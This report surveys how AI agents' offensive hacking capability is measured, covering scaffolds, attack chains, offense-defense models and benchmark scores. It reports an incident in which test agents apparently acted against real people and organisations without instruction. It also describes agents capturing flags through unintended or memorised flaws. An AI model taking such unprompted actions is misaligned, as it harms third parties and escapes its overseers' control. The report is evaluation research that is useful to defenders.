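# Evidence of Offensive Cyber Capability in AI Agents and How to Assess It

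## AI agents that attack computer systems: the background

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through many steps towards a goal someone has set. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Software engineers use agents to write and repair programs. The same agents can look for flaws in other people's software and break into computer networks, an ability that security specialists call offensive cyber capability.

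The evidence about this ability changes quickly. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that nobody had yet reported an AI system carrying out a real attack alone from start to finish. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, discovered that agents in one of its tests had taken action against real people and organisations without being told to. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records no resulting harm.

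### How an agent works

A language model on its own only takes in text and returns text. The software around it, called the scaffold, lets it act on a computer. The scaffold gives the model a description of the goal and the available tools. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to write the next command. The scaffold usually stores notes too, because a long attempt produces more text than the model can take in at once. Evaluators can therefore get different scores for the same model if they use different scaffolds.

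Models handle text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. A token budget caps how many tokens an agent may read and write in one attempt. AISI explains that evaluators set such caps, or similar ones on steps, time or money, to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. This estimate has been checked only for hacking and software engineering, and individual tasks differ considerably from the trend. A small budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so a failure may mean only that the agent ran out of tokens. If success is still rising when the budget ends, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

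When a chatbot only gives advice, the user's skill and patience limit the attack, because the user still has to understand the answer, type the commands, notice what went wrong and come back with the error message. An agent does these steps itself. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that criminals were using models to perform attacks, "not just advise on how to carry them out". In most of the cyber operations in the 2026 edition, AI carried out or coordinated the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. So people can still direct an attack that an agent carries out.

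### The attack chain

A break-in is a sequence of stages, which specialists call the attack chain. Authors divide it differently, but in plain words it runs as follows:

- **Reconnaissance:** the attacker learns what systems the target has and where they might be weak.
- **Preparation:** the attacker assembles the software and equipment for the attack.
- **Initial access:** the attacker gets into a first machine or account.
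- **Persistence:** the attacker makes sure of being able to return.
- **Movement:** the attacker reaches further machines and gains wider permissions.
- **Objective:** the attacker steals data, spies, demands money or disrupts the system.

Skill at one stage of an attack is a poor predictor of success at the whole attack, because the chance of failing somewhere grows with the number of steps. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps. An agent that succeeded at each step 90% of the time and couldn't retry would complete all 32 only about 3% of the time. Real agents can retry, so noticing and recovering from mistakes matters as much as skill at any single step.

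### Flaws, tests and safeguards

A vulnerability is a flaw that weakens a system's security, and an exploit is a working method of using that flaw. Finding a vulnerability can be much easier than turning it into a reliable exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. Attackers often do not need zero-days, because a vulnerability that maintainers have already fixed remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

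Evaluators test agents mostly in two settings. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a self-contained hacking puzzle that ends when the agent retrieves a hidden string, the flag. CTFs are cheap to run, and a computer can mark them. When models solve nearly all the puzzles in a set, the set is saturated, meaning it no longer separates strong models from stronger ones. A cyber range is a simulated network on which an agent can attempt a whole multi-step attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI built ranges because even expert-level CTFs test skills in isolation, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines.

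Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to get the best performance a model can give, for instance by using a better scaffold or a larger token budget. It often includes switching off safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that make a deployed model refuse or block harmful requests. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can disable developers' filters, and does so to measure the model's underlying ability. The results then apply to a version of the model that ordinary customers cannot buy, but they are still informative about attackers because some attackers find ways around safeguards.

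Uplift is how much access to AI improves a person's results. In a proper uplift study, researchers give one group an AI model and another group only a baseline such as internet search, then compare their results. Anthropic's investigators use the word more loosely to mean how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. The investigators have no comparison group, so they must estimate what the attacker would have managed alone. Methods for measuring uplift are still unsettled, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has draft guidance out for public comment until February 2027.

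### Capability, propensity, access and harm

Whether AI "can hack" is four separate questions, though public debate tends to treat it as one. A single answer therefore cannot settle how worried to be.

Capability is what a model can do when someone directs it. AISI's findings about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, concern capability because the evaluators explicitly told the model to attack and gave it access to the network.

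Propensity is what a model does unprompted, and test scores reveal little about it. According to *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, two models with similar pass rates may behave quite differently while reaching the answer, and one may be more prone to disruptive actions. Propensity is also harder to interpret than capability. After its July incident, AISI could not establish how far the agents had believed they were inside a fictional exercise.

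Access means who can use a model and with which safeguards. A developer may keep a model in-house, give vetted organisations access, or sell it to the public through a monitored service. It may also release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Users can remove the safeguards from such a model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Restricting the best models therefore gives defenders time, though perhaps not much. In mid-2026, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

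Harm is the damage an attack does against real defences. AISI's ranges had no active defenders, and agents were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Defenders can also use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them, so a gain in capability can reduce harm.

Bengio and colleagues draw a related distinction between capabilities, propensities and deployment environment when they discuss AI escaping human control. They define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. By that definition, a capability score is one input to a risk estimate, and sometimes a minor one.

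A model with a lower test score can pose a greater risk, as an invented example shows. One model solves 90% of the puzzles in an expert-level test. Its developer lends it to thirty vetted security teams, logs every command, and allows the teams to use it only on their own employers' networks. Another model solves 20% of the puzzles, but anyone can download it. A criminal runs it against 10,000 small firms that have not updated their software in years. Each attempt costs $2 in computing, and one in a hundred succeeds. The criminal therefore spends $20,000 to break into 100 firms, and makes a profit if the average break-in brings in more than $200.

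The arithmetic behind Birch applies to attacks in general. If *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* the average proceeds of a success and *c* the cost of an attempt, attacking is profitable on average whenever *p* × *V* is greater than *c*. When *c* is tiny, attacks can be profitable even if few succeed. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to real agents in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that attackers used to save tailored attacks for valuable targets because skilled labour was scarce, and that cheap agents remove that limit even if they are not expert hackers. They also hold that failed attempts do not meaningfully constrain such an attacker, which goes too far, because a failed attempt can trigger an alarm, get the attacker's servers blocked and give defenders a sample to share, all of which belongs in *c*. Their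 claim is strongest for victims like Birch's, who have nobody watching for alarms.

The risk from each model depends partly on who can use it and how well its targets are protected. If a thief copied Alder's parameters, its 90% score would matter a great deal. Birch would become much less dangerous if the 10,000 firms installed their updates, even though its score would stay the same.

### The kinds of evidence

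Researchers and investigators learn about these matters in eight main ways, and each gives them something different to look at.

| Kind of evidence | What someone actually observes | What it mainly informs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from models | No event at all: an analyst states assumptions about attackers and defences and works out what follows | Possible harm |
| Tests on single tasks | Whether an agent solves an isolated problem with a checkable answer | Capability |
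| Simulated networks | How far along the attack chain an agent gets on machines built for the test | Capability |
| Trials with people | How people with AI perform beside similar people without it | Uplift |
| Flaws found in real software | Vulnerabilities that maintainers can confirm in programs people use | Capability |
| Reported attacks | Traces that attackers left on an AI company's service or a victim's network | Access and harm |
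| Accidents in testing | What agents did beyond their task when the set-up allowed it | Propensity |
| Forecasts | Past measurements or experts' stated beliefs, which a forecaster projects forward | Future capability or harm |

The top and bottom rows need examples because neither involves directly observing what it describes. In *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, Ee, Rosen and colleagues define an agent that could run whole campaigns at the level of today's top criminal hacking groups, and reason about how it would sustain itself and affect relations between states. To make a forecast, one can extrapolate from measured growth in the length of hacking tasks that agents complete, such as the growth reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

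Reported attacks involve real victims, but they are the most heavily filtered evidence, because investigators can report only what they detect and they choose what to publish. Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it has found, and says that they are not typical misuse. Readers therefore cannot estimate the rate of attacks from such a collection.

### Who produces the evidence

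AI developers test their own models before release and publish many of the results. Their threat-intelligence teams, the staff who track malicious users, can read what an attacker typed and what the model did in reply, which outsiders rarely can. But developers have a commercial interest in how their products look, and they cannot see what people do with open-weight models on private computers. Threat-intelligence teams at security and technology companies can find some of the attacks that developers miss, because they trace attacks from the victims' side.

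AISI was founded in 2023 and had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is part of NIST and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its current name is the title of NIST's page on its mission, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the centre studies a different kind of machine. Most of its published cyber evaluations carry the name CAISI.

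ExecutiveGov reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that CAISI had reached agreements that month with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Such agreements are voluntary, so the British and American institutes can examine an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. They can test an open-weight model once it is released, as they did together with the Chinese model Kimi K3.

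METR is a nonprofit research group best known for measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. RAND, an American nonprofit institute with a long history in defence research, analyses threats and the policy options for responding to them. University researchers build many of the public test sets, which anyone can inspect and rerun. However, published problems and solutions can end up in the training data of later models and inflate their scores.

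## Formal and empirical ways to judge a threat

An analyst can assess the danger an attacker poses either formally, by stating assumptions about attackers and defences and deducing what follows, or empirically, by running tests or studying past events and inferring a general conclusion. Most of the evidence about AI agents is empirical. But security specialists were debating the merits of the two approaches long before there were AI agents to test, and much of that debate also applies to agents.

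Formal methods vary in strictness. A threat model is a structured list of who might attack a system, what they want and what means they have. Defenders use it to decide which attacks to guard against. A proof of security is stricter. It shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. Analysts also build mathematical models of attack and defence, using rates and costs to calculate, for example, how many break-ins to expect.

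### What a proof guarantees

*Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017) separates deductive claims from inductive ones. A deductive claim follows with certainty from its premises. Pythagoras' theorem, for example, follows from Euclid's axioms, and no measurement could contradict it. An inductive claim generalises from observations, so a new observation can disprove it. People who have seen only white swans may conclude that all swans are white, but a single black swan would disprove this.

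Deduction gives certainty only about a mathematical object, and only observation can show whether a real thing resembles that object. For example, the textbook formula for falling bodies assumes that there is no air. We need observation, not the formula, to learn that this assumption does little harm for a brick but makes the answer badly wrong for a feather.

Herley and van Oorschot complain that security researchers often prove something about a mathematical system and then speak as if the real system had the same property. Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, gives the example of seL4, the small core of an operating system. Researchers wrote 200,000 lines of proof for its approximately 8,700 lines of code to show, among other things, that it kept confidential data from programs with no right to it. Some years later, other researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that broke that guarantee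 by inferring secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes. The attack would work even if every step of the proof were correct, because the specification contained no requirement about timing.

Proofs are still useful because, in Herley and van Oorschot's words, a proof "concentrates doubt on the assumptions", so a worried user can check a short list of conditions instead of the whole system. Their example is Diffie-Hellman, a standard method by which two computers agree on a secret key. After reports that the US National Security Agency had got around it, researchers could work out where the weakness probably lay because the method rests on few assumptions. Böhme wants engineers to treat every successful attack as a counterexample and use it to repair both the system and the checking method that missed the flaw.

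### Why nobody can observe that a system is secure

Observation has a blind spot too, which Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, sets out. The argument goes like this:

1. To call a system secure is to say that nothing bad will happen to it, with no end date.
2. When something bad happens, people know that the system was insecure. When nothing happens, they cannot tell whether the system is secure or the attack has yet to come. They can therefore observe insecurity but never security.
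3. Suppose someone claims that a defence is necessary, meaning that every system without it is insecure. A critic could refute this only by pointing to a secure system that lacks the defence.
4. Since nobody can observe that a system is secure, the critic can never produce one. No observation can refute the claim.

Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record does not refute the claim that such passwords are insecure, because a thief could still guess the password. One successful attack, however, refutes the claim that a defence is sufficient. AI agents broke into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, even though its builders had not deliberately included a way in.

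Defenders therefore find out, perhaps painfully, when they wrongly believe that a measure is enough, but never when they wrongly believe that one is necessary, so measures accumulate. Herley's most absurd example is the advice to use a different password for every account, which for 100 accounts with reasonably strong passwords means memorising the equivalent of the first 1,362 digits of pi.

The softer claim that a measure improves security is hardly easier to refute. Passengers on ships with and without lifeboats fare the same unless a ship sinks, so equal outcomes do not prove lifeboats useless. Herley's partial remedy is to make advocates name the conditions under which the measure should make a visible difference, and then to look at cases where those conditions hold. "Given a sufficiently motivated attacker" is not a usable condition, because nobody can show that an attacker was motivated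 enough.

Assumptions about attackers are lopsided in the same way. If defenders wrongly assume that attackers cannot do something, a successful attack reveals the mistake, but nothing ever reveals the mistake of assuming that attackers can do something they cannot. Because a threat model is largely a list of things that attackers can supposedly do, tests of AI agents are very useful when they let defenders observe an ability they had only assumed.

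Spring, Moore and Pym (2017), in *Practicing a Science of Security*, object that Herley and van Oorschot, who rely on this argument, hold security research to an outdated standard. Philosophers of science have largely given up the idea that scientists work by trying to refute logical statements. Meteorologists, for example, cannot create hurricanes to study, so they learn from structured observation, which Spring and colleagues take to include case studies and natural experiments. Herley's logic still holds, but evidence that cannot refute a security claim can still be a good reason to stop acting on it. If a million people used short passwords for ten years and thieves guessed almost none of them, that would not refute the claim that long passwords are necessary, but it would give a bank good reason to stop requiring them.

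### What success and failure in a test imply

A system is insecure if some attack on it works, and an AI model is capable of an attack if some way of running the model succeeds. One example is enough to establish either claim, but the opposite claims are much harder to establish. A vendor who says that a product is secure has to rule out every possible attack, and a developer who says that a model cannot break into networks has to rule out every possible combination of prompt, scaffold and token budget.

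One genuine success proves a capability under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the evaluators gave it too few tokens, a poor scaffold or too few attempts. If a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, an evaluator who runs it ten times will see only failures about 90% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, and a hundred failures with a rate of about 3%. Even a hundred failures therefore would not rule out the 1% success rate at which the criminal in the earlier invented example made a profit. These figures account only for chance, not for how the model would perform with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

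Searches for flaws have the same weakness. An earlier Claude Opus model found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser, according to WiredGov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), and Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify 271. The comparison is rough because WiredGov gives no severity ratings for the 271, but it would still have been badly wrong to conclude from the lower count that Firefox had few flaws left. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims more generally that evaluating models in isolation understates the risk, though Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services.

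The claim that "the model could do it if someone tried harder" is unfalsifiable, like the claims Herley criticises, because no number of failures counts against it. Herley's remedy also applies here. Testers can instead claim that the model fails in a hundred attempts with a given scaffold and 100 million tokens, which another team can check and then extend to other scaffolds and budgets. Failures are stronger evidence when testers have tried harder. If skilled people have spent weeks on elicitation and extra tokens have stopped helping, it is reasonable to believe that attackers with similar skill and money would fail too, at least for now.

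The parallel between insecure systems and capable models breaks down because a successful test result is harder to interpret than a successful attack. Herley assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs, such as an emptied bank account. In a CTF, an agent can sometimes produce the flag without the skill that the designer wanted to test, because the model has memorised a published solution or the test has a fault. For example, if the designer of a code-breaking puzzle accidentally leaves the flag in a readable log file, an agent can pass by searching the disk. This shows that the agent looks for shortcuts, which would be useful in a real intrusion, but it doesn't show that the agent can break codes.

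Evaluators can guard against such errors by writing new puzzles and keeping them private, reading the record of the attempt, and running the agent again on an altered version of the puzzle. A success therefore needs checking too, but evaluators only have to check one recorded attempt, whereas nobody can try every way of running a model.

### Models of attack and defence

Tests of agents mostly concern the attacker, while harm also depends on what defenders do with the same tools. Mathematical models can put the two together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides' efforts grow. In their model of cyberattacks, the defender's software contains *N* vulnerabilities. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them, and the defender enough to find *D*. The attacker's zero-days are the ones that the defender missed. As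 long as neither side has found everything, their expected number is:

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, for simplicity, that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody introduces new vulnerabilities in the meantime, and that discoveries rise in proportion to effort until there are none left to make. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days if each side finds one vulnerability, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. More effort on both sides helps the attacker at first, because the two rarely find the same flaws, and later helps the defender, who has found nearly all of them. They get the same pattern from a model of ground invasions, in which a defender with enough troops leaves no weak point in the line.

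To tell which phase the world is in, one would have to know roughly how many vulnerabilities there are, how fast programmers add new ones, and how much attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlap. If AI tools tend to find the same flaws whoever runs them, defenders do better than the formula implies, and Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest collecting data on this. The formula also predicts more zero-days for defenders who don't keep up. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses such organisations. If *D* stays at 2 while *A* rises from 2 to 8, the expected number of zero-days rises from 1.6 to 6.4.

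In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, Lohn and Jackson (2022), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), give a reason to doubt that defenders will soon reach the favourable phase. In their model, the rate at which flaws are found is proportional to time *t* to the power −*α*. Discoveries dry up if *α* is above 1 but continue indefinitely if it is below 1. Experiments with a simple automated technique, which feeds a program randomly altered input until it crashes, gave *α* values between 2 and 4. Participants in bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, had a collective value of about 0.4. At Lohn and Jackson's starting rate, these participants would find about 100 flaws in a piece of software in the first year and a total of about 420 in the first ten years.

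The number of flaws must be finite in reality, as Garfinkel and Dafoe assume, but it may be so large that defenders will not come close to finding them all for many years. Lohn and Jackson conclude that a tool that searches faster could help developers remove the findable flaws before release, while one that searches more inventively could keep finding new ones for attackers to use. Researchers could determine which description fits AI models by measuring their *α*.

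Lohn and Jackson also model the race that begins when someone discloses a vulnerability. In their model, the share of computers an attacker can break into on a given day is the share still unpatched multiplied by the chance that a working exploit exists. They took the delays from studies of real software. Developers have 78% of patches ready before disclosure, so the model covers the other 22%. Users typically take about 100 days to install the patch on half of the affected machines. With these numbers, the exploitable share climbs to 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year.

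Lohn and Jackson then change the inputs to imitate better technology. If developers could write patches instantly, the exploitable share would fall only a little, because most of the delay comes from installing them. If attackers could write exploits instantly, every unpatched machine would be open to attack from the first day. If both happened, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than in the original case, according to CSET's summary of *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*. Installing patches five times faster helps more than writing them instantly. These results assume that the delays at each stage are independent. Lohn and Jackson note that this may be false, since a flaw that is quick to exploit may also be quick to patch.

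A newer model adds a growing crowd of attackers. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, suppose that each attacker working on a vulnerability attracts others until the defender patches it. They derive that the average number of exploits per vulnerability stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than two defensive rates. One is the rate at which the defender discovers vulnerabilities. The other is spare patching capacity, meaning the rate of patching minus the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear. In their starting case, attackers grow at 0.15, discovery runs at 0.25 and spare patching capacity is 0.20, which gives an average of 34 exploits. Then they let AI double the abilities of both sides. Attacker growth jumps to 0.55, discovery reaches only 0.50, and the average becomes infinite. (Most vulnerabilities would still suffer a limited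 number of exploits. A few that stay open for very long would attract so many that the average has no limit.)

This result depends heavily on which rates AI doubles. Attacker growth is the rate at which each attacker draws in others, minus the rate at which attackers finish and leave. Cosandal and colleagues double the first rate, from 0.4 to 0.8, and hold the second at 0.25 to isolate the effect of the other changes, so growth more than triples. If both doubled, growth would be 0.30, below both defensive rates, and the average would stay finite. Doubling every rate in the model would run the same events at twice the speed and leave the average at 34. The average also stays finite in an alternative version of the model where attackers' interest fades over time. So equal progress on both sides can favor attackers, but whether it does depends on facts about attackers that Cosandal and colleagues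 had no data on. They simulated at least a million vulnerabilities for each setting, and the results matched their algebra, but this doesn't show that real attackers behave this way, because the simulation was built on the same assumptions.

### What each route contributes

A model can help identify what to measure even if its forecasts turn out wrong. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson asked what would happen if exploits could be written instantly, which nobody could test at the time. Their answer drew attention to how quickly people install patches, which can be measured. Since the arrival of Claude Mythos, *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has also identified patching as a bottleneck, especially for hospitals and public utilities, where it disrupts work. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion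 from a model in which backlogs grow once flaws arrive faster than organisations can fix them.

Theorists mostly lack numbers. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, considers how AI might change each, and concludes that there is no single answer. According to a footnote, estimates of the cost of an offensive operation vary by a factor of a million. Depending on which estimate is used, the earlier test of whether an attack pays, or a quantified risk model, can give almost any answer.

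Observation corrects false assumptions, but sometimes only after decades. In 1978 two researchers recommended that passwords include capitals, digits and special characters, assuming that people would then choose nearly random strings. Herley and van Oorschot report that for three decades hardly anyone checked this, while organisations worked hard to make users comply. When researchers finally measured real passwords, they found the rule did not have the predicted effect.

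Lohn and Jackson's model may also be going out of date, because its figures for how long exploits take to write come from studies published in 2017 and 2018. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker set hundreds of AI agents on newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program, and achieved the first real break-in in under four hours. That speed is consistent with the old figures, which already imply an exploit within a day for about 13% of vulnerabilities. Researchers would need timings for many vulnerabilities to show that the whole pattern has shifted, and attackers would be exploiting many of them in the meantime. Governments that wait for such data accept those losses, but acting sooner may mean adopting measures that, if Herley is right, no later evidence can show to be unnecessary.

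## Tests on single hacking tasks

Most published measurements of AI agents' hacking ability come from tests on isolated tasks, such as solving one puzzle or exploiting one known flaw. These tests make models easy to compare, but scores have risen so quickly that several benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 no longer distinguish between the best models.

### From task to score

Test designers package each task as a container, an isolated software environment that starts in the same state every time. It usually holds a vulnerable program, programming tools and a description of the goal. An evaluator connects a model to the container through a scaffold, and the agent works until it submits an answer or its budget runs out. A grading program then checks the answer. Because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, evaluators often run each task several times.

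They then report either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and the two can differ a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, describes SRE-Bench, a set of 262 tasks in which agents work out what a program does without seeing its source code. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of them on the first attempt and 68.7% within four attempts. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, four independent attempts would have solved about 96%. Most of its failures evidently came from tasks that it failed every time, so more attempts would probably have added little.

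An automatic check can confirm that an attack succeeded without showing how. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working exploits. It generates a new random flag for each target and keeps it where the agent has no legitimate access. An agent that submits the right flag cannot have memorised it, so it must have broken through the protection, but it may not have used the intended flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them without using the intended flaw. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them without using it. In these cases, the agent had usually come across a nearby flaw that was easier to use.

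Wang and colleagues therefore have a second AI agent read the record of each attempt, and they count a success only if the exploit used the assigned flaw. This count is right for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is, but the larger count, which includes exploits of other flaws, is arguably better for judging the threat from attackers, who can use any flaw that works. The judging agents are fairly reliable. When two of the researchers labelled 58 attempts by hand, the labels from a judge running on GPT-5.5 matched theirs every time, and those from one running on Claude Opus 4.6 matched 56 times. Both of the Claude judge's mistakes were failures marked as successes, and only that judge marked Mythos Preview's attempts, so Mythos Preview's total of 157 successes may be a few too high.

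### The main sets of tasks

The oldest test sets consist of capture-the-flag puzzles. *Cybench* (2024) took 40 from four hacking competitions. The models of the time could not solve many of them, so *Cybench* also split tasks into subtasks to give credit for partial progress. *NYU CTF Bench* has 200 puzzles. Competition puzzles are convenient because their designers have already made sure they can be solved, but most involve small programs with deliberately planted flaws.

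Other sets use flaws from real software. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit 40 web application flaws from CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Early agents exploited up to 13% of them. *CyberGym* (2025) is much larger, with 1,507 flaws from 188 projects. The agent receives a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and has to write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs this input on the program before and after the repair. If the input causes a failure only in the unrepaired program, it has very probably triggered the right flaw.

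Triggering a flaw usually only causes a crash, which is still a long way from exploiting the flaw. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra specialised in security, reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 166 exploits with the same research software.

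*BountyBench* (2025) tests whether agents can detect, exploit or patch 40 flaws for which companies had paid bounties. It assigns dollar values to the detection and patching tasks but not to the exploit tasks, because bounties reward people for reporting and repairing flaws. Together, the agents tested completed detection tasks worth $5,825 and patching tasks worth $14,793.50. These totals measure what the work was worth to defenders and can't be used to estimate the proceeds of a crime, which is *V* in the earlier test of whether an attack pays.

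The hardest sets require a complete exploit. ExploitGym has 898 tasks: 520 from ordinary programs, 185 from V8 (the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser), and 193 from the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). The agent gets an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that runs the agent's own code on the target. In May 2026, with two hours per task, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 solved 54, and no other model solved more than 15.

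These results come from targets with several standard, decades-old defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the defences on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) leaves the defences on and uses only 41 flaws, all in V8. Lee and Brumley object to marking exploits as simply right or wrong. If a crash is enough to pass, a model that can only crash a program scores as well as one that can take it over, and if only a takeover counts, a model that got most of the way scores the same as one that got nowhere. They instead test 16 abilities separately, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker likes. The grader uses no AI judge. For many of the abilities, it hides a random value and checks whether the agent's program can obtain it, so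 a program that merely claims success earns no credit.

In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely reached the faulty code and often caused a crash, but they almost never got further. Of these, only GPT-5.5 reached the top of the ladder, on one flaw and only with its developer's own scaffold. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, reached the top on 18 of the 41 flaws.

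Those results are now out of date. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic, reports in *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* that Cybench scores rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that three models scored between 81.8% and 85.6% on CyberGym in June 2026. By November, scores above 80% were common on the Cybench, CyberGym and NYU CTF leaderboards, according to *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

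| Test set | Tasks | What the agent must do | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Retrieve a hidden flag | 82% (November 2025) |
| NYU CTF Bench | 200 | Retrieve a hidden flag | Often above 80% (November 2026) |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Exploit a known flaw in a web application | Saturated; OpenAI retired it by September 2026 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Trigger a known flaw | 85.6% (June 2026) |
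| BountyBench | 40 | Detect, exploit or patch a flaw | $5,825 detecting, $14,793.50 patching (2025; history) |
| ExploitGym | 898 | Run its own code by using the assigned flaw | 48.5% (November 2026) |
| ExploitBench | 41 | Climb a ladder of 16 abilities | 100% (September 2026) |

### AISI's suite

AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks have four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Apprentice tasks correspond to less than a year of experience, and expert tasks typically correspond to ten years or more. AISI ran each task on the two lower levels ten times for older models and five times for models since GPT-5, with up to 2.5 million tokens per run. It ran each task on the two upper levels five times, with up to 50 million tokens.

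No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level. Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate on a single task reliably, but averaging over the tasks in a level removes much of the noise, and luck cannot plausibly explain a rise from zero to 73%.

### Leaked answers

Contamination occurs when published solutions leak into a model's training data. Some of the Cybench scores that Irregular presents for older models had to be lowered because of it.

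Irregular's experts design its private suite, Atomic Tasks, to avoid any overlap with public puzzles. On the hard tasks, the best models scored near zero until mid-2025 and about 60% by late autumn. The models can't have found the solutions online, so the rise is good evidence that the similar jump on Cybench was mostly real. Scaffolds were improving at the same time, however, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the models themselves. Outsiders also cannot check private tasks for faults.

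Contamination is harder to deal with when the tasks use real flaws, because these are public by nature. In one case included in GPT-6 Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, OpenAI reports that Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in V8 and used it to take over the program. The exploit worked, but it relied on memory of a flaw that the task had not mentioned, and ExploitGym's judge would have rejected it.

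OpenAI responded by building a new version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. According to noze, Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, compared with 100% and 78.5% on the original. The drop can't be attributed entirely to contamination, because the original score combines the best results from five attempts and gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the new results as rates of full code execution. The newer flaws may also be harder. Astra's lead over Sol on flaws that neither could have memorised is still strong evidence of a real gain in skill. During this test, Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

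### Faulty tasks and graders

A grader can reject correct answers. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a set of 344 tasks on finding flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel, addressed this by running each answer on three versions of the program, which recovered valid solutions that simpler graders had rejected. OpenAI then found that this grader could not determine accurately enough which part of the code had caused a failure, which limited scores. OpenAI added an AI agent that audits each attempt and reported the improvement to the maintainer.

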